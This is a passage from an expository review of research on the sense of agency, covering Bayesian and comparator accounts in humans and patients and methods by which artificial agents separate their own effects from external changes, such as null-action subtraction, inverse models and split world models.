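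The weighing account has an advantage for events beyond the body, because a person who flicks a switch has no motor command for the light bulb. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, point out that the comparator account grew out of experiments on sensations closely tied to a movement, whereas in standard experiments on agency people judge events in the environment. They argue that even for movements a comparator is unnecessary, because a simpler model based on the motor signal alone explains agency equally well. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) gives some reason to treat agency over movements and agency over their outcomes separately. On average, people's confidence tracked the accuracy of their judgements equally well for both, but people who did well at one did not tend to do well at the other.

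The weighing account is also harder to refute, because a theory that allows any clue to have any weight can fit almost any result after the fact unless the weights are fixed in advance.

### The odds that a touch is one's own

Bayesian causal inference fixes the weights by the rules of probability. It treats "I caused this" and "something else caused this" as competing explanations and asks how well each accounts for the evidence. If d is the delay between a person's tap and the touch that follows, then

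P(mine | d) / P(not mine | d) = [p(d | mine) / p(d | not mine)] × [P(mine) / P(not mine)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after taking the delay into account. The first ratio on the right measures how much better the delay fits the person's own tap than it fits an outside cause. The second is the prior odds, which reflect everything the person believed beforehand, including whether they thought anyone else was around.

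Suppose a person's own touches arrive on time on average, with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and a touch from outside is equally likely at any moment in a half-second window centred on the expected time. An on-time touch then has a probability density of 0.0080 per millisecond if it is the person's own and 0.0020 if it is not. The ratio is 4, so with even prior odds the probability of "mine" is 80 per cent. If the touch comes 100 milliseconds late, the density for the person's own touch falls to 0.0011, the ratio to 0.54, and the probability of "mine" to 35 per cent. The table also shows the effects of a stronger prior belief and of a noisier prediction, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds.

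| Delay | Even prior odds | Prior odds of 4 to 1 for "mine" | Even prior odds, noisier prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80% | 94% | 67% |
| 100 ms | 35% | 68% | 55% |
| 200 ms | 0.1% | 0.5% | 21% |

When a touch arrives 100 milliseconds late, prior belief alone can determine whether a person judges it to be their own. A person alone with the apparatus will probably claim the touch, while a person who suspects the experimenter of interfering will not. In this calculation, the longest delay at which the touch still feels like one's own rises from 83 milliseconds with even prior odds to 118 milliseconds with odds of 4 to 1 that the person caused it. The comparator account would instead set a fixed limit.

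A noisier prediction makes people less sure that touches arriving on time are their own and more likely to claim touches that arrive late, so a single fault can cause both under-attribution and over-attribution. Retraining like Kilteni and colleagues' would move the expected time to 100 milliseconds and swap the first two figures in each column.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain intentional binding, in which people judge an action and its outcome to be closer in time than they were. Many researchers treat binding as a measure of agency. In the model, it depends on how reliable the signals about the action and the outcome are, how consistent they are with the action causing the outcome, and how strongly the person already believed in that causal link. Binding can therefore occur even when the action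 was unintended, as long as the person is confident that it caused the outcome.

### The test on two sets of data

Eckert and colleagues tested Bayesian causal inference on data from two earlier experiments. In one, 32 people stroked a finger across a ridged surface at a set speed, so that the ridges would vibrate the skin at either 40 or 240 hertz. Shortly before the finger reached the ridges, a device on the finger sometimes vibrated briefly at one of those two frequencies, and people said whether they had felt it. They missed more of the vibrations that matched the frequency of the coming ridges. In the model, this happens because the brain mistakes a matching vibration for an effect of the stroke, which is a small case of over-attribution in healthy people.

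The model did better than one in which people's answers reflected only a personal habit of saying yes or no. The odds in its favor were only about 3.3 to 1 for any one person, but multiplied over 32 people they came to roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1. However, the model clearly underpredicted how many of the matching vibrations people would detect, and those are the trials that matter most to the theory.

In the other experiment, 23 people moved a handle, or had a machine move it for them, while watching a video of their hand delayed by 0 to 417 milliseconds. They said whether they noticed a delay. The model weighs whether what the person sees and feels has one cause or two separate causes, and reports a delay when two are more probable. It beat the habit model by more than a hundred million to one for the average person. It also beat a model that always assumed one cause and one that always assumed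 two.

These models are easy to beat, however, because none of them uses the delay to infer whether there was one cause or two. Eckert and colleagues did not test their model against a comparator model, so the results don't show which of the two describes people better. Their model did reproduce the finding that people overlook longer delays when they move their own hand, but only after the researchers fitted it separately to the active and passive trials. It therefore describes the difference without explaining why moving one's own hand should cause it.

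### Patients who disown what they did

The clearest case of under-attribution is a man with damage on both sides of the brain to visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex, described in *False Perception of Motion in a Patient Who Cannot Compensate for Eye-Movements* (Haarmeier and colleagues, 1997). Whenever he followed a moving target smoothly with his eyes, he saw the stationary world move as fast as his eyes were moving. Healthy people subtract about four-fifths of the image motion that their eye movements cause on the retina, whereas he subtracted none. Haarmeier and colleagues suspect that the damage affected a region that serves as the comparator for visual motion.

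Psychiatrists and psychologists have tried to explain some symptoms of schizophrenia in the same way. These symptoms of the psychiatric illness can include hearing voices and believing that someone else controls one's movements. Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that a faulty corollary discharge might be responsible, and Frith later built the comparator account around such symptoms. In this account, if the prediction is missing or wrong, the patient's own actions and inner speech produce a large residual, and the patient attributes them to someone else.

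Several findings fit this account. Whitford and Ford count more than a dozen studies in which the auditory response during speech shrank less in people with schizophrenia, or in young people at high risk of it, than in healthy people. Patients also do better at matching forces. According to *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (2026), healthy people press too hard with the finger and are more accurate with the robotic lever. This gap is smaller in patients because their own press feels closer to its real strength. Poor concentration or low motivation would make patients worse at the task, so neither easily explains the result.

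Liermann-Koch, Thielen and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls*, give a more complicated picture. They recorded brain activity in 27 patients and 30 healthy people who pressed a button every five to seven seconds and heard a tone with each press. The participants then sat still and listened to the same sequence of tones. In a third run they pressed the button without any tone, and the researchers subtracted that recording to remove the brain's response to the movement. They measured N1, a dip in voltage about 100 milliseconds after a sound begins, and P2, the peak that follows. The table gives the average size of each, in microvolts, over three electrodes.

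| Response | Group | Self-made tone | Replayed tone | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Healthy | 3.9 | 7.6 | 49% |
| N1 | Patients | 5.2 | 7.0 | 25% |
| P2 | Healthy | 4.0 | 6.9 | 42% |
| P2 | Patients | 2.8 | 5.9 | 52% |

Liermann-Koch and colleagues found that N1 suppression in patients was statistically significant and about half as large as in healthy people, although their discussion describes it as absent. The two groups did not differ reliably in P2 suppression. If the corollary discharge had simply failed, suppression of both responses should have been reduced, unless P2 depends on some other process. Liermann-Koch and colleagues think the two components may reflect different mechanisms, but nobody yet knows what P2 measures in this setting.

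These results are also group averages. The groups differed by about 1.4 microvolts in their N1 response to self-made tones, but the standard deviation within each group was between 2 and 3, so little can be inferred from the measurement about any single person. Neither N1 nor P2 was related to the severity of patients' symptoms, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain those symptoms. Small samples, unreliable measures and medication may hide a real connection, and all 27 patients were taking antipsychotic drugs. An earlier study by Ford and colleagues had found more N1 suppression in people with stronger brain activity in preparation for the press, but Liermann-Koch and colleagues did not.

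*A Bayesian Account of the Sensory-Motor Interactions Underlying Symptoms of Tourette Syndrome* reports that people with functional motor disorders, like people with schizophrenia, match forces accurately. People with these disorders have abnormal movements that no neurological disease explains, and they usually experience the movements as involuntary. Reduced attenuation may therefore have more to do with disowning movements than with schizophrenia itself, which would leave hearing voices without a specific explanation.

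### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

Some patients say that another person puts thoughts into their minds. Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, quotes one who said that thoughts such as "Kill God" came from "this chap, Chris". In a survey of 100 patients who heard voices, 46 also reported inserted thoughts. These reports are a problem for the comparator account, because a thought moves no muscle and so has no obvious motor command to copy.

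One answer is that much thinking is silent speech, which is a kind of action. Whitford and Ford report that activity in the motor cortex precedes inner speech, as it does speech aloud, and that inner speech also reduces the response of the auditory cortex. Whitford and colleagues (2025) found that this reduction was abnormal in patients with schizophrenia, especially those who heard voices. This ties the measure to a particular symptom, which the button-press experiment did not do. But this explanation applies only to thoughts in words, and some patients describe voices without any sound.

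Even if the mechanism is right, it doesn't by itself explain why the patient moves from "I didn't do this" to "Chris did". A failed prediction might make a thought feel unintended, but healthy people have unintended thoughts all the time without concluding that another person is thinking them. Langland-Hassan gives the example of a tune that keeps running through one's head.

The philosophers George Graham and G. Lynn Stephens proposed that patients disown thoughts that clash with their beliefs and desires, and infer that another mind produced them if the thoughts also seem intelligent. Langland-Hassan objects that many voices are friendly and useful. One young woman heard her dead father and grandmother give her sensible advice about buying a car. He also points out that the belief that someone is inserting thoughts into their minds clashes badly with what patients believed before falling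 ill, yet they accept that belief as their own.

Langland-Hassan's proposal keeps the comparator but treats it as a filter. Normally the brain filters out the predictable sensory part of inner speech, and he argues that when the filter fails, a person's own words can seem to come from outside. This better explains why inserted thoughts feel different from a tune in the head. It does not obviously explain why the patient attributes the thoughts to a particular agent, which prior beliefs and context seem more likely to explain.

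### Misjudging authorship without being ill

Healthy people are most likely to credit themselves with a result they didn't cause when they want that result. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson showed this in 1979 with students who could choose whether to press a button before a green light might come on. In one version, the light came on three times out of four whether or not they pressed, but students who were not depressed still tended to think they had some control over it. They had often seen the light follow a press, and gave too little weight to how often it came on without one. When results are bad, people tend to make the opposite mistake. *It's Not My Fault* describes this self-serving bias, in which people blame outside causes for losses and injuries they caused themselves.

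Belief can also take away the sense of having acted. Under hypnosis, a person told that their arm will rise by itself may raise it and feel that it rose on its own. Deeley (2026), in *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality*, likens such movements to the symptoms of functional disorders, which people also experience as involuntary. He attributes this experience to signals from higher levels of the brain, which carry beliefs and expectations and can override or distort signals from the senses. The motor system still sends the command, so a copy of it should be available, but the person does not feel that they caused the movement.

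Facilitated communication had far more serious consequences. A facilitator supported the hand or arm of someone who could not speak, often a person with autism, while that person apparently typed on a keyboard. The method spread quickly in the early 1990s, and families read messages they believed were from their children, including accusations of sexual abuse. Researchers then tested the method by showing the facilitator and the disabled person each a picture that the other could not see, and asking for a typed answer naming the picture. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different. When they differed, the typed answers named what the facilitator had seen.

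Most facilitators were sincere, and many were shocked by the result. They had chosen the letters and guided the hand to them, so they had whatever copy of their own motor commands the brain provides. But they were certain that the other person was typing, and each sensible word seemed to confirm it. In Bayesian terms, their prior odds were so heavily against "mine" that the evidence from their own movements could not outweigh them. More practice would not have corrected the mistake, because the facilitator normally knew the answer, so the same words were expected whichever of them was typing. The researchers exposed the mistake by giving the two people different information, so that the expected word depended on who was typing.

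## Learning what an action changes by comparing it with doing nothing

An artificial agent that learns from its own experience has much the same problem as the facilitators. Its records combine the effects of its actions with changes that would have happened anyway, and a forward model trained on them learns to predict the two together.

RunBot, the two-legged robot whose model learned the effects of gravity, shows how much a forward model's predictions depend on its training data. *Using efference copy and a forward internal model for adaptive biped walking* (Schröder-Schetelig, Manoonpong and Wörgötter, 2010) describes the robot as 23 centimetres tall at the hip, with a movable weight on top that lets it lean. Its forward model is a tiny neural network that predicts an accelerometer's reading from copies of eight motor signals and the angles of four joints. The network learned from ten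 walks on a level floor with the weight in a fixed position. RunBot then summed the residuals over time and leaned forward when they indicated that it was moving more slowly than predicted.

On a track that steepened to 3.7 degrees, RunBot fell every time without this correction and finished 18 of 20 runs with the best setting. The residual indicated a slope only because the training data contained no slopes. Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues kept the weight still during training for a similar reason. They expected that training with the weight in many positions would bring the residual on level ground near zero in all of them, and the weight would then drift. In effect, their choice of training data determined what the robot treated as external.

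### The effect of an action as a difference

Wilkins and Stathis propose that the agent should learn what happens when it does nothing and subtract that. Write X′(a) for the next observation if the agent takes action a, ∅ for the null action, and E for an average over everything that can vary. The effect of a is then

δ(a) = E[X′(a)] − E[X′(∅)]

Suppose the sun is climbing and the lamp robot's reading starts at 40. The reading rises to an average of 75 when the robot turns on the lamp and 45 when it does nothing. The sun adds 5 on average in both cases, so subtracting 45 from 75 cancels its contribution, as in the coin-toss example, and gives the lamp's effect, 30.

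An overall average can describe something that never happens. In an example from Wilkins and Stathis, an agent tries to step into a neighbouring space that is sometimes occupied. If the space is free 70 per cent of the time, the average effect of trying is 0.7 of a step, although the agent always moves a full step or none. They therefore concentrate on the effect for a given observation x:

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

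The effect is one step if the agent can see that the space is free, and zero if it can see that the space is occupied.

This definition also changes what the residual means. Suppose the reading goes from 40 to 78 one morning. A comparator that predicts only the lamp's 30 units attributes the other 8 to the sun. Under the new definition, the robot attributes 30 to the lamp and 5 to the sun's usual climb, which leaves 3 unexplained. Wilkins and Stathis treat those 3 as model error that more training should reduce. But some of that remainder may come from an outside event that no model could have predicted, such as a gap in the clouds.

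### The training procedure

A single neural network does all the predicting. Let m(x, a) be its prediction of how much the observation will change if the agent takes action a. Training repeats these steps:

1. In several copies of the environment at once, the agent observes x and picks an action a using its policy.
2. It takes the action, observes x′, and records the total change, x′ − x.
3. It queries the network with the null action. The answer, m(x, ∅), is its estimate of the outside change.
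4. It queries the network with the action it took and subtracts the first answer. The difference, m(x, a) − m(x, ∅), is its estimate of its own effect.
5. It adds the two estimates, compares the sum with the recorded change, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Then x′ becomes the new x.

The sum in the last step is simpler than it looks:

[m(x, a) − m(x, ∅)] + m(x, ∅) = m(x, a)

The null term cancels, so the procedure trains an ordinary forward model. The only new part is querying the model twice and subtracting one prediction from the other. The network therefore learns directly about outside changes only on steps when the agent does nothing. If the policy never picks the null action, m(x, ∅) is a guess based on other actions. Similarly, if the lamp robot rests only at night, its estimate of the sun's effect at noon is a guess.

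### Results in three environments

The first test was Cartpole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The agent can push left, push right or apply no force, which is the null action. The model attributed the pushes to the agent and the pull of gravity on the pole to the outside, which RunBot's model could not do. It also learned that a push immediately changes only the velocities, not the positions, as in the simulation.

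In Freeway, an Atari game, the agent controls a chicken crossing a busy road and sees only the screen. The model attributed the chicken's movement to the agent and the cars' movement to the world, without being given any information about which pixels were the chicken.

Wilkins and Stathis modelled the last environment, Artificial Ape, on the experiments with monkeys on turntables. The agent turns its view left or right in a three-dimensional scene of moving cubes, and in one version it stands on a platform that also turns at random. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, the image barely changed, but the model still recovered both turns. The platform's colour helped by showing which way the platform would turn next. Without some cue, a network that minimises squared error can predict only the average of the possible turns.

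Wilkins and Stathis present these results as graphs and images, without summary error scores. The separation is easy to see, but the graphs and images don't show how accurate it is or how it compares with other methods.

### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning the outside change is the same whichever action the agent takes. Suppose the room has an automatic blind that lowers slightly in bright light, and turning on the lamp lowers it just enough to cancel the sun's 5 units. The reading now rises by 30 with the lamp and by 5 without it, so the estimated effect is 25. This is the correct total effect of turning on the lamp, including the blind's movement, but it isn't the amount of light the lamp supplied, which was 30 units, with the sun adding nothing. The robot would need a second sensor, perhaps outside the window, to detect this.

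A robot can estimate a lamp's average effect correctly and still be wrong about its effect on every single morning. Suppose the reading ends at 40 or 50, equally often, when the robot does nothing, and at 70 or 80, equally often, when it turns on the lamp. The lamp may add 30 every time, or it may add 40 on mornings that would have ended at 40 and 20 on mornings that would have ended at 50. Both possibilities produce the same records, because the robot can't observe the same morning both with and without the lamp. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a forward model cannot settle such cases from ordinary experience alone, however large the model or the dataset. Wilkins and Stathis's "individual effect" is therefore an average over occasions that look alike to the agent.

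The same paper offers a partial remedy based on physics. A boat's engine and a hidden current push it separately, so over a short time the current shifts the boat by about the same amount whatever its heading. An agent can estimate where another heading would have taken the boat by adding the predicted difference between the two headings' effects to the boat's actual final position. For the lamp robot, the morning that ended at 78 would have ended at 78 − 30 = 48 without the lamp. In four simulators, this correction explained 86 to 96 per cent of the variation in what would have happened, compared with 38 to 46 per cent for the forward model alone. The correction fails when the disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command.

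Wilkins and Stathis also assume time independence, meaning that an action's effect does not change over time. They give ageing in animals as an example of where this assumption fails. If the robot's bulb fades until it adds only 24, the model will still predict 75, but the sensor will read 69 on average. This error can be recognised because predictions go wrong only when the robot uses the lamp. If the sun's behaviour had changed instead, predictions would also be wrong when the robot does nothing.

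A hidden confounder leaves no such trace. The robot with the timer turned on its lamp only at seven, when the sun was adding 10. If it does nothing only at noon, when the sun adds nothing, the subtraction gives 40 − 0 = 40, which still includes the sunrise in the lamp's effect. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it, while the model receives only the camera image. The recorded headings then contain information about the current that the model lacks. An autopilot that steers from the same camera, with some random variation, avoids the problem.

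### When outside changes drown out the action

Even if every assumption holds, the agent may need a lot of data. Suppose passing clouds make the sun's contribution vary with a standard deviation of 20 units. The difference between one morning with the lamp and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 28, nearly as large as the effect. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 3, the robot needs about 90 mornings of each kind. With a simulator that can replay the same clouds with and without the lamp, one pair of mornings is enough.

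Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, used such pairs to train a network only on the differences between actions, not on the full future. For four simulated bodies, they mixed 64 randomly drifting signals that no action could influence into all the agent's observations. They then gave the trained models new goals and counted how often each model picked the best first action.

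| Simulated body | Random choice | Ordinary forward model | Network trained on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 25% | 99.98% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 20% | 26% | 96% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 27% | 64% |
| Walker | 20% | 30% | 31% |

For all four bodies, the ordinary forward model's estimates of what actions changed were less accurate than assuming that actions changed nothing. This matters for Wilkins and Stathis's method, which trains an ordinary forward model and subtracts afterwards. By then the network may have used most of its capacity on the clouds. However, the test was harsh, because Chen and colleagues forced each network to compress its predictions into eight numbers and the forward model's errors could build up over 12 steps. Wilkins and Stathis predict only one step.

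A real robot can't repeat the same conditions with a different action, so training on pairs mostly requires a simulator. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way around this for some kinds of model. The method trains an ordinary generative model, works backwards from an observed outcome to the random numbers that would have produced it, and reruns the model with those numbers and a different action. The agent still can't tell whether the lamp adds 30 every morning or alternates between 40 and 20. But Kim and colleagues point out that an agent improving its policy doesn't need to know, because any version that fits the records gives the right policy update on average.

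### What counts as doing nothing

This method requires a null action, and in many settings it isn't obvious what that is. In *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Corcoll and Vicente (2020) reject the idea of a null action. They argue that doing nothing has an effect, since an agent that stands still while an enemy walks up to it loses a life. Instead, they compare each action's outcome with the most common outcome across all available actions.

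Wilkins and Stathis call this objection a "conceptual oversight". They reply that the agent does lose a life, but the environment causes the loss, and the null action by definition causes nothing. For example, an agent with five actions might lose a life if it stands still or moves up, but not if it moves left, right or down. The last column uses Chen and colleagues' baseline, the average over all actions.

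| Action | Change in lives | Compared with standing still | Compared with the most common outcome | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still or move up | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Move left, right or down | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |

If the baseline is standing still, dodging counts as saving a life and freezing counts as doing nothing. If the baseline is the most common outcome, freezing counts as losing a life and dodging counts as doing nothing out of the ordinary. The two actions differ by one life under every baseline in the table. Chen and colleagues prove that, within their family of baselines, changing the baseline shifts every action's score by the same amount, so it never changes which action looks best. An agent that only has to choose an action can therefore use whichever baseline is convenient. The baseline matters when the agent has to report what it caused, or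 when its designers reward or penalise it for its effects.

Researchers who want to penalise AI systems for side effects have faced the same question. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. If doing nothing is the baseline, the crash counts as an outside event, and keeping the car on the road counts as a large effect of the system's actions. That may be a fair account of what steering does, but few people would agree that a driver who let go of the wheel didn't cause the crash.

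The comparison also depends on when the inaction starts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes an agent that did nothing instead of its last action from one that did nothing for the whole episode. Suppose the lamp robot turned on its lamp yesterday and left it on. The lamp will stay on if the robot does nothing now, so comparing with inaction that starts now counts the lamp's 30 units as part of the outside world. A robot logging daylight would record 30 units too many. Comparing with a robot that had done nothing since yesterday gives the right answer. Wilkins and Stathis replace only the latest action with inaction, so in their Cartpole test the cart's motion from earlier pushes counts as external. For effects that last longer, they suggest comparing an action followed by several null actions with null actions throughout, but they leave this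 to future work.

The agent's presence can have effects too. If the robot stands in front of the window, its shadow darkens the room whether or not it acts, so comparing with any null action misses this effect. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers both a world in which the agent has never acted and one in which it outputs something people would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string. Lindner and colleagues note that an earlier proposal used a world in which nobody had deployed the agent. Comparing with that world would count the shadow as an effect, but the agent can never observe such a world and has to imagine it.

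Looking further back or ahead causes problems in chaotic environments, where a small action can change almost everything that follows. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a set of chaotic test environments, notes that doing nothing in them leads to a range of outcomes, so one has to compare two distributions instead of two states. A single run with the action may differ greatly from a single run without it, even if the action makes no difference on average.

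### A small network that loses its action

Wilkins and Stathis tell the agent which action to subtract. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) asked whether a network would learn to separate its own effects just by predicting what comes next. The network had fewer than 100,000 parameters and predicted four wavy, slightly noisy signals. In one version, it also produced an action from its internal state, and this action was added to one of the signals. In a control version, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same average, spread and smoothness over time.

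Ye then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The network that had produced its own action recovered to 74.8 per cent of its original accuracy, and the control to 57.2 per cent. Ye argues that the difference must come from the causal link, since both had lost a signal with the same statistics. But the signals also differed in predictability, and that alone might explain the difference in recovery. The network's action was a function of its own state, so its state contained everything needed to predict the action, which was not true of the noise.

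Ye relies more on a second experiment, in which networks first learned to encode whether they were acting. After that training signal stopped, this information could still be read correctly 94.9 per cent of the time from the network whose action affected what it observed, but only 53.9 per cent of the time, close to chance, from the control.

Two of Ye's failures are relevant to the null action. In a version on a two-dimensional grid, the network had no valid action while it was still, so there was nothing to compare and learning collapsed. In another, Ye trained the network to maximise how much its predictions improved when it was given its own action. It settled on an almost constant action, and being given the action no longer helped, because a predictor without that information can learn a constant just as well.

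These are toy systems, and Ye's tables cover a single run, except for one comparison over five runs. The results show that this kind of separation can arise in a very small network under favourable conditions, but they are not evidence that large models or animals arrive at it in the same way.

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's measure in another small simulated agent and tested whether detecting its own effects changed what the agent did later. Over 40 runs, two versions of the agent detected their effects equally well, and both avoided a harmful action while they had access to memories of it. After Han erased those memories, only the version that had also used self-caused events to adjust its long-term preferences kept avoiding the action. The other version never did, but Han had switched off its long-term learning, so erasing its memories removed the only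 place it could have stored what it had learned.

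## Finding which observations an agent can control

A robot with a camera receives far more numbers than the lamp robot. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000, and most of these usually depend on things the robot can't affect, such as clouds, passers-by and wallpaper. A forward model trained on all of them can waste capacity on predicting the clouds, as Chen and colleagues' test suggested. The robot would learn faster if it first worked out which variables its actions can change (controllable variables) and which evolve regardless of what it does (exogenous variables).

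An agent can find which observations it controls in three main ways. It can learn an inverse model and keep only the information that helps it infer its own actions. It can build a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, with separate parts for controllable and exogenous variables. Or it can act at random and test which observations respond. Inverse models and split world models work on raw images and can learn from recordings, but they can give wrong results when a hidden cause affects both the agent's actions and its surroundings. Acting at random prevents the hidden cause from influencing the actions, but it is only possible where the agent is allowed to act that way.

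### Guessing the action

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that walks beside a pond and sees the scene through a camera. The image depends on the agent's position and on ducks, ripples and changing light. If there are 20 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, a model that predicts the next image must deal with 20,000 combinations, although the agent can change only which of the 20 positions it is in.

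An inverse model takes two images and infers the step the agent took between them from its change in position. Ducks moving through the scene don't help with this, because they move in the same way whichever step the agent takes. If training also favours a compact internal code, there is no benefit to encoding the ducks. Nobody has to label the data, because the agent records its own commands. Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, liken this training signal to the brain's efference copy.

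However, comparing only consecutive images can discard too much information. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a row of six rooms, and stays where it is if it drives into the wall at either end. Label the rooms A, B, C, A, B, C. A move to the right always changes the label from A to B, B to C or C to A, and a move to the left does the reverse. The label stays at A only when the robot hits the left wall, and at C only when it hits the right wall. Each action can be identified from the labels before and after it, so training doesn't force the network to distinguish the first room from the fourth, even though the robot can choose which of them to be in.

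The remedy is to compare images further apart in time and infer the first action taken between them. Suppose the robot starts in the second room and takes two steps. If it ends in the first room, it went left and then hit the wall. If it ends in the fourth, it went right twice. A network that gives the first and fourth rooms the same label can't infer whether the first step was left or right, so training now favors different labels. Separating the second room from the fifth requires comparing images three steps apart.

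*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of error on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions. A one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reproduce it, merged positions that looked alike. Their multi-step method, AC-State, recovered all nine and ignored a television, flashing lights and toy birds in the background.

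### What the proofs require

Efroni and colleagues gave the problem a precise form, which they call an exogenous block Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the state has a controllable part s and an exogenous part e, and they evolve separately:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

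The agent can't disturb the ducks, because the action appears only in the first factor, and since the exogenous part, e, appears only in the second, the ducks can't block the path either. Efroni and colleagues also assume that each image could have come from only one combination of s and e, and that e is irrelevant to the agent's task.

Their algorithm tries sequences of actions, one step longer each time, and trains a classifier to guess which sequence led to each image. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they probably lead to the same controllable state, and the algorithm drops one. When the controllable part behaves almost deterministically, the number of samples needed grows with the number of controllable states and doesn't depend directly on the number of duck arrangements. However, the agent must return to the same starting state before every attempt.

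AC-State works from a single uninterrupted run. It trains an encoder f, which turns each observation x into a code, to minimise

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k)

averaged over gaps k from 1 up to some maximum K. This quantity is small when the two codes make the first action easy to infer. Among all the encoders that reach the minimum, the method picks the one with the fewest distinct codes. Without that second requirement, the encoder could simply copy the whole image, ducks included.

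Lamb and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this recovers exactly the controllable state, provided that the world has the form above and three further conditions hold:

- There are finitely many controllable states, and each action has a fixed result in each of them.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other in at most D steps.
- The policy that gathers the data tries every action in every controllable state, and its choices don't depend on the exogenous variables.

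The first condition, a finite number of states, excludes smooth movement. In practice it also excludes a robot that handles many objects, because the number of possible combinations becomes too large. The second condition excludes a robot that can break something or get stuck. The third excludes the lamp robot, because its timer makes its actions correlate with the sun's daily cycle.

Even under these conditions, the proof had a gap, because Lamb and colleagues assumed that looking D steps ahead was enough. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) give an example with only four states in which D is 3 but AC-State needs to look 4 steps ahead. They proved that it may need up to 2D² + D steps, which is 210 when D is 10. They also constructed cases in which AC-State fails if it looks fewer than roughly D²/2 steps ahead, so the number of steps it needs can grow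 with the square of D.

In some worlds, an inverse model can't recover the full controllable state, however many steps it spans. One of Levine and colleagues' examples works like a small tram network. At the depot the agent chooses the left or right loop, and each loop has two stops before it returns to the depot. The agent must have chosen left to reach either stop on the left loop, so an inverse model can merge the two. But knowing only that the tram is on the left loop isn't enough to predict whether the next step will take it to the second stop or back to the depot. Levine and colleagues therefore add a forward model to predict the next code from the current code and the action. Merging the two stops would make this prediction impossible, so the encoder has to separate them. They prove that the combined method, with enough steps, also recovers the controllable state in worlds with cycles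 like this one.

### Inverse losses without the guarantee

Most robots move smoothly through infinitely many positions, so none of these proofs covers them. Developers use inverse losses anyway. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a network to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code from the current code and the action. With only that objective, the network can give every image the same code, which makes prediction easy and the model useless. This failure is called collapse. To prevent it, they add a one-step inverse model:

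loss = forward error + λ × inverse error

Here λ is the weight of the inverse error. This error stays high if the codes collapse, because identical codes carry no information about which action the agent took.

They first tested this on pictures of moving dots. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, the code varied in only two directions, which matched the position of the controlled dot. When the agent controlled two dots independently, the code varied in four directions. In another test, the agent could move a triangle, but the triangle rotated at random. A decoder trained to rebuild the image from the code drew a blob, the average of the triangle's orientations.

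They also tested planning on four simulated tasks. On one of them, moving a cube with a robot gripper, the model reached the goal 84 per cent of the time. When a safeguard that pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution replaced the inverse loss, the same network reached the goal 59 per cent of the time. The two versions performed roughly equally on the other three tasks.

Inverse losses can help language-model agents too. In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to shop on a simulated website. Its success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.0 per cent when it also had to predict the next page and infer which action had led from one page to the next. Without the inverse loss, it reached 64.5 per cent. The researchers did not test whether the model had learned to separate what it controls from the rest, so the gain could have come from extra practice with the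 website.

### Splitting the world model

An inverse loss trains a network to keep controllable information, but it doesn't provide a separate place for exogenous information. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the code into 128 numbers for the controllable part of the scene and 64 for the rest. One forward model uses the action to predict the controllable part, and a second predicts the rest without it. An inverse model must be able to infer the action from the controllable part, and the training penalises the encoder if a similar model can infer it from the other 64 numbers. The planner uses only the controllable part.

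To test this, Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table compares their model with Ivashkov and colleagues' model and with LeWorldModel, which has the bell-shaped safeguard but no inverse loss. For the latter two models, the scores without rectangles come from the papers that introduced them.

| Task and number of rectangles | LeWorldModel | Inverse loss, undivided code | Divided code |
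|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-jointed arm), none | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| Reacher, 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T (pushing a block), none | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| Push-T, 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Push-T, 64 | not tested | 27% | 57% |
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms), none | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| TwoRoom, 32 | not tested | 46% | 82% |

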